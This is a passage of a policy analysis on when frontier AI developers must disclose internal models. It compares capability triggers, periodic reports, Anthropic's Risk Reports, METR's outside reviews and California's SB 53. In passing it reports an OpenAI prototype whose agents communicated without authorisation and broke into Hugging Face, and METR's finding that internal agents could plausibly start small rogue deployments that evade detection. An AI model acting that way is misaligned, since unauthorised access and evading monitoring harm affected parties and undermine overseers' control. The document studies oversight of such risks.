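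The Hugging Face case only partly supports his position. Monitoring that OpenAI already used elsewhere would probably have caught the agents in time, so a company with a proper safety margin might not have needed a new report for each model. But OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run that fed into the prototype. Evidence from an earlier model, or even from an earlier stage of the same run, would have made the prototype look safer than it was.

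Greenblatt makes an exception for models that are well ahead of anything the company has released. If such a model has been in internal use for longer than a set period, the developer would have to cover it in its next quarterly report. To reduce the burden, the rule could apply only above a certain absolute level of capability and allow a further delay of a few months. Greenblatt admits that "well ahead" is hard to define and that a company could stretch the definition without being too obvious.

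The exception largely resolves his own complaint about rushing, because developers don't have to finish a document before using a model. It should also reduce resistance, since most internal models would never qualify. Some resistance would remain, because the models that did qualify would include the ones companies most want to keep quiet about. The exception does less to reduce complexity. The developer still has to establish when internal use began, although a two-week error matters less when the set period is several months. It now also has to measure the capability gap.

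The exception works well for a large lead that a company keeps secret for a long time. It would probably have missed OpenAI's prototype. OpenAI began training its new research models in May at the earliest and had deactivated this one by 28 July, so the episode lasted less than three months. OpenAI called the prototype "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two were comparable in scale, and nothing suggests a lead of the size Greenblatt has in mind. Much of the danger came from the prototype's persistence and the missing safeguards. Delaney and colleagues' scope test would have covered it, because the test counts reduced safeguards as well as capability.

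Under this trigger, the disclosure date for Model M is on or soon after 1 January. The table also applies Greenblatt's exception, assuming M is far enough ahead to qualify, the set period is two months, and the quarterly report is due on 31 March.

| Version of the rule | M's developer must disclose by | Days after internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| Before internal use starts | 1 January | 0 |
| Within 14 days, as in the Institute's guide | 15 January | 14 |
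| Greenblatt's exception | 31 March | 89 |
| Greenblatt's exception with a further three months' delay | 30 June | 180 |

In the last row, the public hears about M only one day before it can buy the model. A report from either of the earliest dates, 1 or 15 January, would correctly place M below its capability threshold, but it would soon be out of date because M crosses the threshold on 1 February. Under the Institute's guide, the crossing would probably undermine the January safety case. The developer would then owe an update by 15 February, but it would have to run the right test to know that.

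## Disclosure at fixed intervals or after a fixed delay

Under a calendar trigger, a developer only has to establish which models it has on a given date, such as the last day of a quarter, and report on them. The trigger doesn't depend on a test result or on when internal use began. Outsiders know when each report is due, so they can notice a missing one, even from a company that has never launched a product. Because a company has to report even when little has changed, its silence is also easier to interpret than under a capability trigger, where a company that publishes nothing may have found nothing or may not have looked.

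### The proposals

Greenblatt favours quarterly reports. His second choice is a report within a fixed period after each release, such as a month. A late report would not hold up a launch in either case, so managers would have less reason to rush safety staff. For unreleased models that are far ahead of public ones, he would let the company wait a few months longer, so that it has time to decide what to disclose and is less likely to give away a coming product. He thinks this delay is probably acceptable unless AI progress speeds up massively.

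Cotra, who now works at METR, made a narrower proposal in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast and career advice. She suggested that companies announce their highest internal benchmark scores every three months for skills such as hacking, software engineering and autonomous work. Companies already publish scores like these at launch and don't regard them as sensitive, so the proposal would mainly change the timing.

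She also suggested that companies could instead keep reporting at launch but guarantee that their internal models will never be far ahead of their public ones. A strict guarantee could cause trouble when a company withholds a model for safety reasons. Anthropic, for example, might have had to choose between selling Claude Mythos Preview to the public and ending its own use of it. Outsiders also couldn't check the guarantee without seeing the internal scores.

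Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. They name two benchmarks, RE-Bench for AI research engineering and SWE-Bench Pro for software engineering. Both take a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably, so Charnock and colleagues don't ask for scores after every small change. They prefer a separate periodic report to a chapter in a system card, because a card may cover only the internal work that went into the released model.

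*Under the Radar*, a mid-2026 paper from the think tank America First Policy Institute, suggests the shortest interval. It lists periodic reports to US government agencies as one policy option and gives monthly reports as an example. Companies would report the benchmark scores of their best undisclosed models, the computing power they devote to using those models, and known vulnerabilities.

Delaney and colleagues would use quarterly reports to catch small changes that add up to a large one. The length of each report would depend on how much had changed. If little had changed, a developer could reaffirm its earlier safety case, update figures such as the number of people with access, and cite recent expensive tests instead of repeating them. This would make frequent reports much more practical.

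### What an interval leaves hidden

Let *P* be the interval between reporting dates and *D* the time the developer needs to prepare and publish a report. If a model enters internal use at a random point in the interval, it waits half an interval on average for the reporting date, and then another *D* for publication. A model that enters internal use just after a reporting date waits the whole interval first. So:

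average delay = P/2 + D

longest delay = P + D

For quarterly reports that take a month to prepare, the delay before disclosure averages 2.5 months and can reach 4. The public's latest information is a month old when a report comes out and almost four months old by the time the next one replaces it.

Only some of the proposals set a firm interval, and none gives a preparation time. The table uses assumed preparation times of zero for scores and one month for a full report. For comparison, large American public companies have 40 days after a quarter ends to file their financial results.

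| Proposal | Interval | Preparation | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports, the America First Policy Institute's example | 1 month | None | 0.5 months | 1 month |
| Cotra's quarterly scores | 3 months | None | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| Charnock and colleagues' scores | At most 90 days | None | 1.5 months or less | About 3 months |
| Greenblatt's quarterly reports | 3 months | 1 month | 2.5 months | 4 months |

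How much a delay hides depends on the speed of progress. Let *r* be that speed relative to today's, so that *r* = 2 means twice as fast. Then:

most undisclosed progress = r × (P + D)

None of the proposals includes this arithmetic, which assumes that *r* stays constant. If reports are quarterly and take a month to prepare, a developer can have up to four months of undisclosed progress at today's pace. At *r* = 2, the maximum is equivalent to eight months of progress at today's pace, and at *r* = 10 it is equivalent to 40. About 40 months passed between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and progress was slower in the first part of that period than it is now.

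If progress is accelerating, readers will also underestimate how much they are missing. Suppose *r* rises evenly from 1 to 3 over the four months. The average is 2, so eight months of progress goes unreported. A reader who assumes the pace hasn't changed since the last report would expect four.

A periodic report gives earlier warning than a system card only if it comes out before the model does. The America First Policy Institute estimates that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. Suppose a developer releases each model after two months of internal use. If quarterly reports take a month to prepare, the delay between a model's first internal use and its appearance in a report is spread evenly between one and four months, so only a third of the models would be reported before release. Scores published without preparation time would appear before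 release for two-thirds of the models if published quarterly, and for all of them if published monthly.

Two recent cases show that quarterly reports can come too late to warn people about a new model. Mythos Preview entered internal use on 24 February 2026. A report on that quarter would have been due on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic published the model's card. If, by the end of June, OpenAI's staff were using the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, a report would have been due on 30 July, more than two weeks after the break-in ended. Quarterly reports are more useful for models that stay internal for a long time or are never released, and for showing how fast a company is moving.

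If a developer had to disclose each model after a fixed delay of four months from first use, the longest wait would be the same as with Greenblatt's quarterly reports, but that would be the wait for every model. The developer would also have to identify the first day of internal use. Starting the delay at release is simpler, but a deadline one month after release would mean a total wait of three months for a model released after two months of internal use and seven months for one released after six.

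Greenblatt's allowances for unreleased models also add to the delay. If the qualifying period is two months and the further delay is three, as in the earlier Model M example, a model that just misses one quarterly report can go undisclosed for 2 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 9 months.

### The safety buffer

By the time outsiders read a quarterly report, the developer may be using a better model than any in the report. Greenblatt accepts this because he treats results from one model as evidence about the next, as long as the developer's safeguards have a margin of safety.

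Suppose a developer reports that its safeguards are strong enough for the models it had on 31 March and for models up to six months more advanced. A reader in July can still rely on that conclusion if the developer has made less than six months of progress since March. If the safeguards were only just strong enough in March, the report stops being good evidence once staff start using a more dangerous model.

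For a six-month buffer to last until the next report, the most undisclosed progress must not exceed six months:

r × (P + D) ≤ 6 months, so P + D ≤ 6/r months

| Pace of progress (*r*) | Most progress hidden by quarterly reports with a month's preparation | Longest *P* + *D* within a six-month buffer | Longest interval if preparation takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 6 months | 5 months |
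| 1.5 | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 6 | 24 months | 1 month | None |
| 10 | 40 months | 18 days | None |

Quarterly reports are frequent enough until progress reaches 1.5 times the pace that the buffer assumes, and at least one company may already have passed that point. Greenblatt uses the 2025 rate of progress as his baseline. METR puts Anthropic's progress at about 1.3 to 3 times its pace before late 2025, so a six-month buffer set at the old pace would last about 4.6 months at the low end of that range and two months at the high end. The usual quarterly report takes four months, so it would arrive in time at the low end but two months late at the high end.

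The calculation also assumes that capabilities improve smoothly. When o1-mini came out, the public record jumped 6.6 points, or almost six months of progress at 14 points a year. Progress inside OpenAI was probably smoother, but a similar jump between two internal models would use up nearly the whole buffer at once, however often the company reported. A general index can also miss a sudden gain in one dangerous skill.

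Demonstrating a margin is also hard, because a developer can't test its safeguards against a model it hasn't trained, but it can ask skilled people to stand in for a stronger model. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A company that claims a six-month buffer should at least be able to withstand attacks like his.

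### Intervals that shorten as progress speeds up

Greenblatt would have developers report more often if automating AI research greatly accelerated progress. Above *r* = 6, however, a month's preparation alone exceeds the six-month buffer, so developers would also have to prepare reports faster. At *r* = 10, a developer could report every 11 days if it prepared each report in a week. A safety team could hardly produce a careful new argument that often. It could publish automated test scores and monitoring figures and update the full argument less frequently, but readers would then have to rely on an older argument for why the new results were acceptable.

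A larger buffer would not make the quarterly schedule work either. At *r* = 10, the safeguards would have to cover models that are more advanced by the equivalent of 40 months of progress at today's pace. Past some point, a company that wants its published evidence to remain valid has to slow down its use of new models.

Anthropic's 2024 policy tied its tests partly to progress instead of time, and a reporting rule could do the same to shorten its intervals. It could require a report once the developer's best score had risen 3.5 points since the last report, or after three months, whichever came first. At 14 points a year, the two conditions coincide. If the pace of progress doubled, a report would be due every six weeks, and at ten times the pace, every nine days. Charnock and colleagues' "major internal update" is similar, but the company decides what is major. A points rule leaves the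 company less discretion, as long as the tests are hard enough to register further progress.

### Who would measure the pace

If the interval depends explicitly on *r*, someone has to measure *r*. The developer has the best data but also a reason to choose a low number, because a lower *r* means fewer reports. Even an honest developer may not know the true value of *r*.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, shows the difficulty. By mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

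None of these figures gives a value for *r*. OpenAI had much more computing power than in 2025, which could explain some of the extra experiments. People still did most of the high-level planning, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of activity, because the work hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck. It calls its measurements preliminary, but argues that companies should have to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI.

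An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to understate the pace of progress, but needs access and time. METR's team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's data, which is longer than a reporting interval would be at *r* = 3. At *r* = 10, Anthropic would have made as much progress during the study as it would in about 25 months at today's pace.

Cotra's quarterly scores would give a rough measure of *r*. A rise of 3.5 points on an index like Epoch's would mean *r* = 1, and a rise of 7 would mean *r* = 2. But Epoch's range of uncertainty for a single model can span almost seven points. Using the same tests each quarter would cancel out some errors, but one quarter's change would still be weak evidence that progress had doubled. A regulator might have to wait for several reports to tell, and the interval would have been too long in the meantime.

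Cotra therefore wants evidence about companies' work as well as test scores. One of her measures is the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. This share indicates how much authority a company has given its models, and it would have to rise for humans to stop limiting the speed of research. She thinks a measured increase in the rate of new discoveries would be a clear but very late signal. Outsiders can't collect either kind of evidence. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that companies disclose their progress in automating research, along with information on several related subjects, and notes that they have no duty to disclose most of this information.

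Because these estimates are so uncertain, a legislature could put the burden of proof on developers by setting a short default interval, such as a month, and letting a developer report quarterly if it showed that progress remained slow. Uncertainty would then lead to more reports instead of fewer, although companies that really were moving slowly would have to file some unnecessary ones.

### How companies could weaken the reports

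A company that knows the reporting dates can plan around them. If Model M's developer had begun using the model on 31 December, a report on that quarter would have been due on 31 January. The developer can keep the model secret for three more months by starting on 1 January instead.

This advantage is limited, because postponing internal use means doing research with a weaker model. If a developer is willing to wait up to two weeks to get past the end of a quarter, only models that become ready in the last two of its 13 weeks are affected, and the average disclosure delay across all models rises from 2.5 months to about 2.9. Shorter intervals reduce the advantage further. This kind of timing is therefore a real weakness but probably not a decisive one, unless a developer badly wants to hide a particular model.

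Choosing favourable benchmarks may do more damage. A company could drop a test when the score starts to look alarming, give the model less computing time, or report only on skills that attract customers. Cotra points out that companies have reasons to worry about appearing too fast or too slow, since rapid progress invites imitation and slow progress disappoints investors. A single "highest score" for each skill also leaves out how many models produced those scores and what staff are using the models for.

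Fixing the list of tests in advance would prevent some of this, especially if companies had to keep running old tests for a while after adopting new ones. Delaney and colleagues want developers to explain what they left out, because readers otherwise cannot tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. They also want a technical annex with the instructions, tools and scoring rules behind each result. But companies can train their models to do well on any test they know about, and models eventually outgrow a fixed list. Mogensen and Stockton, in *Beyond benchmarks*, summarise another problem that Cotra raised: tests are tidier than real work, so they tend to exaggerate how well a model can do that work. Scores are most useful for comparing one quarter with the next under the same conditions.

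Reports can also become outdated, even when developers publish them on time. A report that correctly describes a developer's models as of 31 March does not cover a new one that staff start using on 2 April. Developers may also copy most of the previous report when they believe little has changed, which makes it easy to overlook a series of small changes.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes an invented company, RobotCorp, whose safety case for an AI system with permission to merge code expires after three months. The case covers updates during that period, but if RobotCorp moves to a new version of the underlying model, it must revalidate the case before the system can merge code again. The expiry date limits how old the case can become, and revalidation covers sudden changes. A quarterly disclosure rule could combine the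 two in the same way, with a short notice for any new model that the last report does not cover.

A false or incomplete report is much harder to detect than a missing one. Charnock and colleagues accept that readers without access to internal models may be unable to confirm what a developer writes. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could later be used against them. This offers some protection, but only if the truth eventually comes out.

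### Placing the duty on the company

Periodic reports suit duties that apply to a company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers instead of particular models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and a law could base the threshold on computing spending instead.

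In one outline of a disclosure rule, a covered company would report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose major decisions likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm.

A company-wide duty to disclose at fixed intervals avoids having to decide when an update amounts to a new model, because it makes no legal difference whether the developer calls something a new model, an update or a product.

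It also covers risks that a report on one model would miss. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a company has a highly capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous, unpublished biological data, and a much weaker model that knows some of that data. Each model might look acceptable alone, but the two could be dangerous together. Poor vetting of staff or careless handling of a valuable training method can also create risks that aren't specific to any one model.

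A spending test is easier to apply than a capability threshold and gives developers no reason to avoid testing. It also covers companies that sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, and the America First Policy Institute says the US government has no visibility into it. A company-based duty would apply to Safe Superintelligence once its spending passed the limit.

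Companies could try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American courts and regulators already have ways to treat related businesses as one, and that evasion would be conspicuous among so few frontier developers. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller companies whose models are well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer to that, although they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

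Requiring developers to disclose major decisions brings back some of the judgement that fixed dates avoid, because developers have to decide which decisions are major. If a developer wrongly treats a decision as minor, the next regular report should still cover its effects, at most *P* + *D* later, whereas a vague trigger without regular reports sets no limit on the delay.

For Model M, the first-quarter report is due by 30 April, a month after the quarter ends. That is 119 days after internal use began and 88 days after M crossed its threshold. Because M entered internal use on the first day of the quarter, the 119-day delay is nearly the longest this rule allows. The table compares this disclosure date with the dates under the other proposals.

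| Rule | First report that covers M | First report after M crosses its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at major updates or every 90 days, if M counts as a major update | 1 January | 1 April at the latest |
| Monthly scores, published at once | 31 January | 28 February |
| Quarterly scores, published at once | 31 March | 31 March |
| Quarterly report, due a month after the quarter ends | 30 April | 30 April |
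| Report within 30 days of public release | 31 July | 31 July |

Charnock and colleagues' rule produces the earliest report on M, but the monthly rule produces the first report on what M can do after it crosses the threshold. Under Charnock and colleagues' rule, the developer can wait the full 90 days before publishing new scores, unless the crossing comes with another major update.

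## What periodic reports and outside reviews have shown so far

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published Risk Reports on something close to a regular schedule, independent of its launches, and METR has reviewed parts of them. METR has also assessed four developers at once, on a date unrelated to their product launches. These efforts are voluntary and few, but they give some evidence on whether disclosure works without a launch.

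### The rules Anthropic set itself

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. Each report describes the company's models and safeguards as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic added this allowance in July 2026 so that staff would not have to incorporate last-minute changes. Greenblatt argues for periodic reports based on the same concern about rushed work.

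Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. They must cover other internal models only if Anthropic has determined that those models could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of the models in an earlier Risk Report.

Besides meeting its 30-day deadline for analysing a much riskier internal model, Anthropic must publish an analysis between regular reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly. A system card counts as earlier analysis for these interim updates, but only earlier Risk Reports count for the regular reports. Model 2 was only somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which already had a system card, so Anthropic probably didn't have to tell the public about Model 2 before the next regular report.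 But the previous Risk Report had focused on the weaker Claude Opus 4.6, so the next one probably had to cover Model 2.

If Anthropic waits the full six months and uses the full 30 days, a model that staff start using just after a coverage date can go unreported for about seven months. The average wait is about four months. Under Greenblatt's quarterly schedule, with a month's preparation, the longest wait is four months and the average is two and a half. Seven months is longer than a six-month safety buffer even if progress has not sped up, so the interim updates matter a lot.

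In each report, Anthropic must also describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in its last report and explain any decision since then to start using a riskier internal model. Outsiders learn about such decisions late, but the people making them know they will have to defend them in writing.

### February, April and August

The practice grew out of a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR (2025) reviewed the report in October 2025, about five months after Opus 4 was released. Anthropic argued that the report's conclusion would also hold for future models within a stated scope, which is close to Greenblatt's idea of treating one model as evidence about the next.

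Anthropic published the first report under the new policy, its *Risk Report* (2026), on 24 February. The report assessed all the company's activities, including models that ran only internally. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, the risk of sabotage by its own models as very low but not negligible, and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It based most of this assessment on Opus 4.6, which it called its most capable model. The report was already out of date when it appeared, because Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview that same day.

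The next regular report came 171 days later, so the reporting schedule gave no early warning of Mythos Preview. The public learned about the model from a leak in March, caused by a security lapse, and from the system card Anthropic published on 7 April, when limited access began. In a separate risk report published with the card, Anthropic examined whether this one model's autonomous actions could contribute significantly to later harm.

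Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of 14 August covered its models as of 15 July, so it used the full 30 days allowed. Mowshowitz remarks that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

Much of the news in the August report was unrelated to a launch. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, although it thought the evidence could plausibly support the old rating. It also disclosed Model 2, which Axios reported staff were already using heavily. If staff got access between 1 July and the report's coverage date, Anthropic disclosed the model 30 to 44 days later.

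Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its safeguards, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes as the most serious thing in the document. From May 2025 to April 2026, the automated filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations. Anthropic listed the filters among its protections in February 2026, while they were still off for contractors, and readers learned of the gap about four months after it ended. The delay does not necessarily mean that anyone was hiding the gap, since a company can report only the failures it has found. But outsiders who read only launch documents might not have heard of it.

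The core of these reports does not cover cybersecurity. Mowshowitz finds this odd, though he understands Anthropic's argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to qualify. The omission weakens the case for replacing system cards with periodic reports, because skill at cyberattacks was the main reason Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market. An internal model that improved only in that skill would not trigger the 30-day update either.

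### How long the outside reviews took

METR reviewed one section of the February report and two sections of the August report.

| Anthropic's report | Section | METR's review | Time since the report | Time since the date the report covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Automated research | 8 May | 73 days (2.4 months) | 73 days |
| 14 August | Misalignment | 20 October | 67 days (2.2 months) | 97 days |
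| 14 August | Automated research | 5 November | 83 days (2.7 months) | 113 days |

By 5 November Anthropic had finished Model 4, which was not among the models under review. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, those 113 days brought as much progress as more than seven months at the old pace.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. In May, METR objected that the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that it had considered the full automation of research but overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. Six months later, Anthropic and METR were arguing about that possibility. In an updated review, METR noted that Anthropic's case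 depended substantially on evidence that was not public.

Separating the report from a release did not by itself make it careful. Its mistakes are the kind one would expect in a rushed document, even though no launch depended on it. It was published the day the rewritten policy took effect, so it may have had a different deadline.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion from the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because, since Opus 4.6 went on sale, METR had tested the model and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field. In March, METR (2026) similarly agreed with a separate Anthropic report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

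That is a problem for disclosure before release. Model 2 has no customers, so its reviewers cannot use evidence from months of customer use. They need more evidence from inside the company to be as confident, which they would not get just from a longer deadline.

METR also asked Anthropic for better surveys and for evidence that would reveal acceleration sooner. According to Brinsa, the private version of the Risk Report included a numerical estimate of the acceleration and several leading indicators by August. METR may not have caused the change, but a company that must publish again within six months has an early chance to act on criticism, and readers can see whether it did.

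### Who decides what a reviewer may publish

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was a light one, based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text. If no review had appeared, however, readers could not have known whether Anthropic had vetoed it or METR had been too busy to do it.

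For the November review, METR saw the private report and a large amount of other internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic was less sure in private than in public that its acceleration was below a factor of two, and the public learned this only because METR had read both versions of the report.

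Under its own policy, Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. It must also share the complete report with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version hid something important.

The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of Anthropic's board, can also request a review, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report.

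Anthropic's announcement on 10 November that it had met the threshold could make the next review compulsory. But the rule refers to a *model* that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic based its announcement on the company's overall pace and on models it expects to have, so the rule may not apply. The next Risk Report is due by 14 February 2027. If the rule applies, Anthropic will ask reviewers to publish within 30 days of receiving the report. Each of the 2026 reviews took more than twice that long, counted from the report's publication.

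Model M illustrates what the system can achieve when the dates are favorable. Suppose M's developer follows Anthropic's policy and publishes a report on 24 February, with 25 January as the coverage date. The report could include M but omit the capability threshold that M crossed on 1 February. If that threshold concerned automated research and the developer judged M significantly riskier than earlier models, a separate analysis would be due by 3 March. An outside review published 73 days after the February report would appear on 8 May, 54 days before M's public release.

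### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* extended periodic assessment to several developers. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also provided non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which of its non-public facts could appear in the public report.

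METR assessed each company as a whole, with whatever models it had at the time. METR chose this design so that it could repeat the assessment periodically without waiting for a release.

METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' efforts to detect and stop them. It expected this to change substantially within months. The report came out on 19 May, 64 days after testing ended, so a good part of that time had passed before anyone outside could read it.

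METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. If testing for that round ended in mid-December and publication again took 64 days, a model that entered internal use just after the first round might not appear in a published report for 11 months. Later rounds may go faster, since the pilot was a first attempt at an unfamiliar process, but the four companies will still each have to agree on what can be public.

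The pilot also lacked one of the main advantages of a calendar trigger, which is that outsiders notice when a report is missing. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without METR announcing it. Outsiders therefore know that four companies stayed to the end, but they can't tell whether others began and left.

Companies could redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only when it thought the removed material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some supporting details were removed without notice. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the overall assessment. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced both the silent exit and how hard it pushed back on redactions.

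None of the four companies could block METR's public report. METR sent them a draft a week ahead as a courtesy but did not ask for their approval, which some earlier agreements had required before it could publish. The terms have improved for reviewers, although a company that disliked them could still have declined to take part.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's study of research acceleration covered a single company in much more depth. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR to examine its data and interview its staff while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. They consider the findings significant because most information about AI's risks comes from the companies that build it.

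According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal records of test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR published its assessment on 5 November, a week after the work ended. Outside reviews can therefore reach the public in less than two months, at least when the reviewers are already working inside the company and only one company has to approve the text.

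METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Part of the answer was already public in system cards. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks earlier, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models gave about 1.7, and adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. On the headline number alone, the assessment added little to what was disclosed at release.

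Yet the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Perhaps they had discounted a company's estimate of its own progress, or had waited for evidence about the internal models. Either way, they learned something from an outside team with access that they had not learned from the cards.

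Redactions kept readers from following all of METR's reasoning. Anthropic told METR that it made the many redactions to avoid helping "other AI developers" move faster. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to combine it. Outside experts who cannot see this evidence cannot tell whether they would interpret it differently.

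Financial dependence does not explain the compromises. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. In August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But a company can still withdraw an evaluator's access. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. METR passes that test on revenue, but any evaluator that specialises in confidential access will have trouble being fully independent of the companies that grant it.

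### OpenAI, Google and Meta

The other developers have disclosed less in this way, or less regularly. METR's *Updates* lists eight reviews, evaluations and security exercises in 2026 that each concern a single company, six about Anthropic and two about OpenAI. One of OpenAI's was an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The other was a three-week examination of how the company monitors its internal agents, published on 22 October and not tied to a launch. Google and Meta appear in METR's four-company pilot but have no entry of their own.

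OpenAI published figures on its research acceleration in a separate document three days after the first system card for GPT-6 Astra. Google included its assessment of research acceleration in the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, and so published it alongside a product. An incident can also prompt disclosure, as when METR briefly investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in.

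METR wants periodic outside assessment of internal AI use across the industry, with clearer standards for what companies must show the assessor and the public. It has also published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. For now, the terms vary by engagement, and in 2026 METR worked with Anthropic under at least three different sets. In the spring, Anthropic could quietly withdraw but could not block publication. For the October review, it could veto publication of anything. For the November assessment, it could remove the evidence but not the main conclusions.

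## When the laws in force require disclosure

Companies volunteer for METR's assessments and negotiate the terms, but they have less discretion over legal duties. As of December 2026, two disclosure laws for frontier models are in force, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. New York and Illinois have enacted laws much like California's that take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has no equivalent statute and has relied on executive orders and export controls.

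Broadly, these laws require developers to tell the public about a model when someone outside the company first uses it, and to send state offices confidential reports on internal use at regular intervals.

### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The act covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

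Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic report contains mostly product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card.

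Under the statute, a risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

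A large developer must send summaries of its risk assessments for internal models to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it chooses "another reasonable schedule" and informs the office in writing. The statute does not define "reasonable" or require the office to agree to the schedule.

Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller developers, so one that skips its basic report faces no fine under this law.

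### Partners count as third parties

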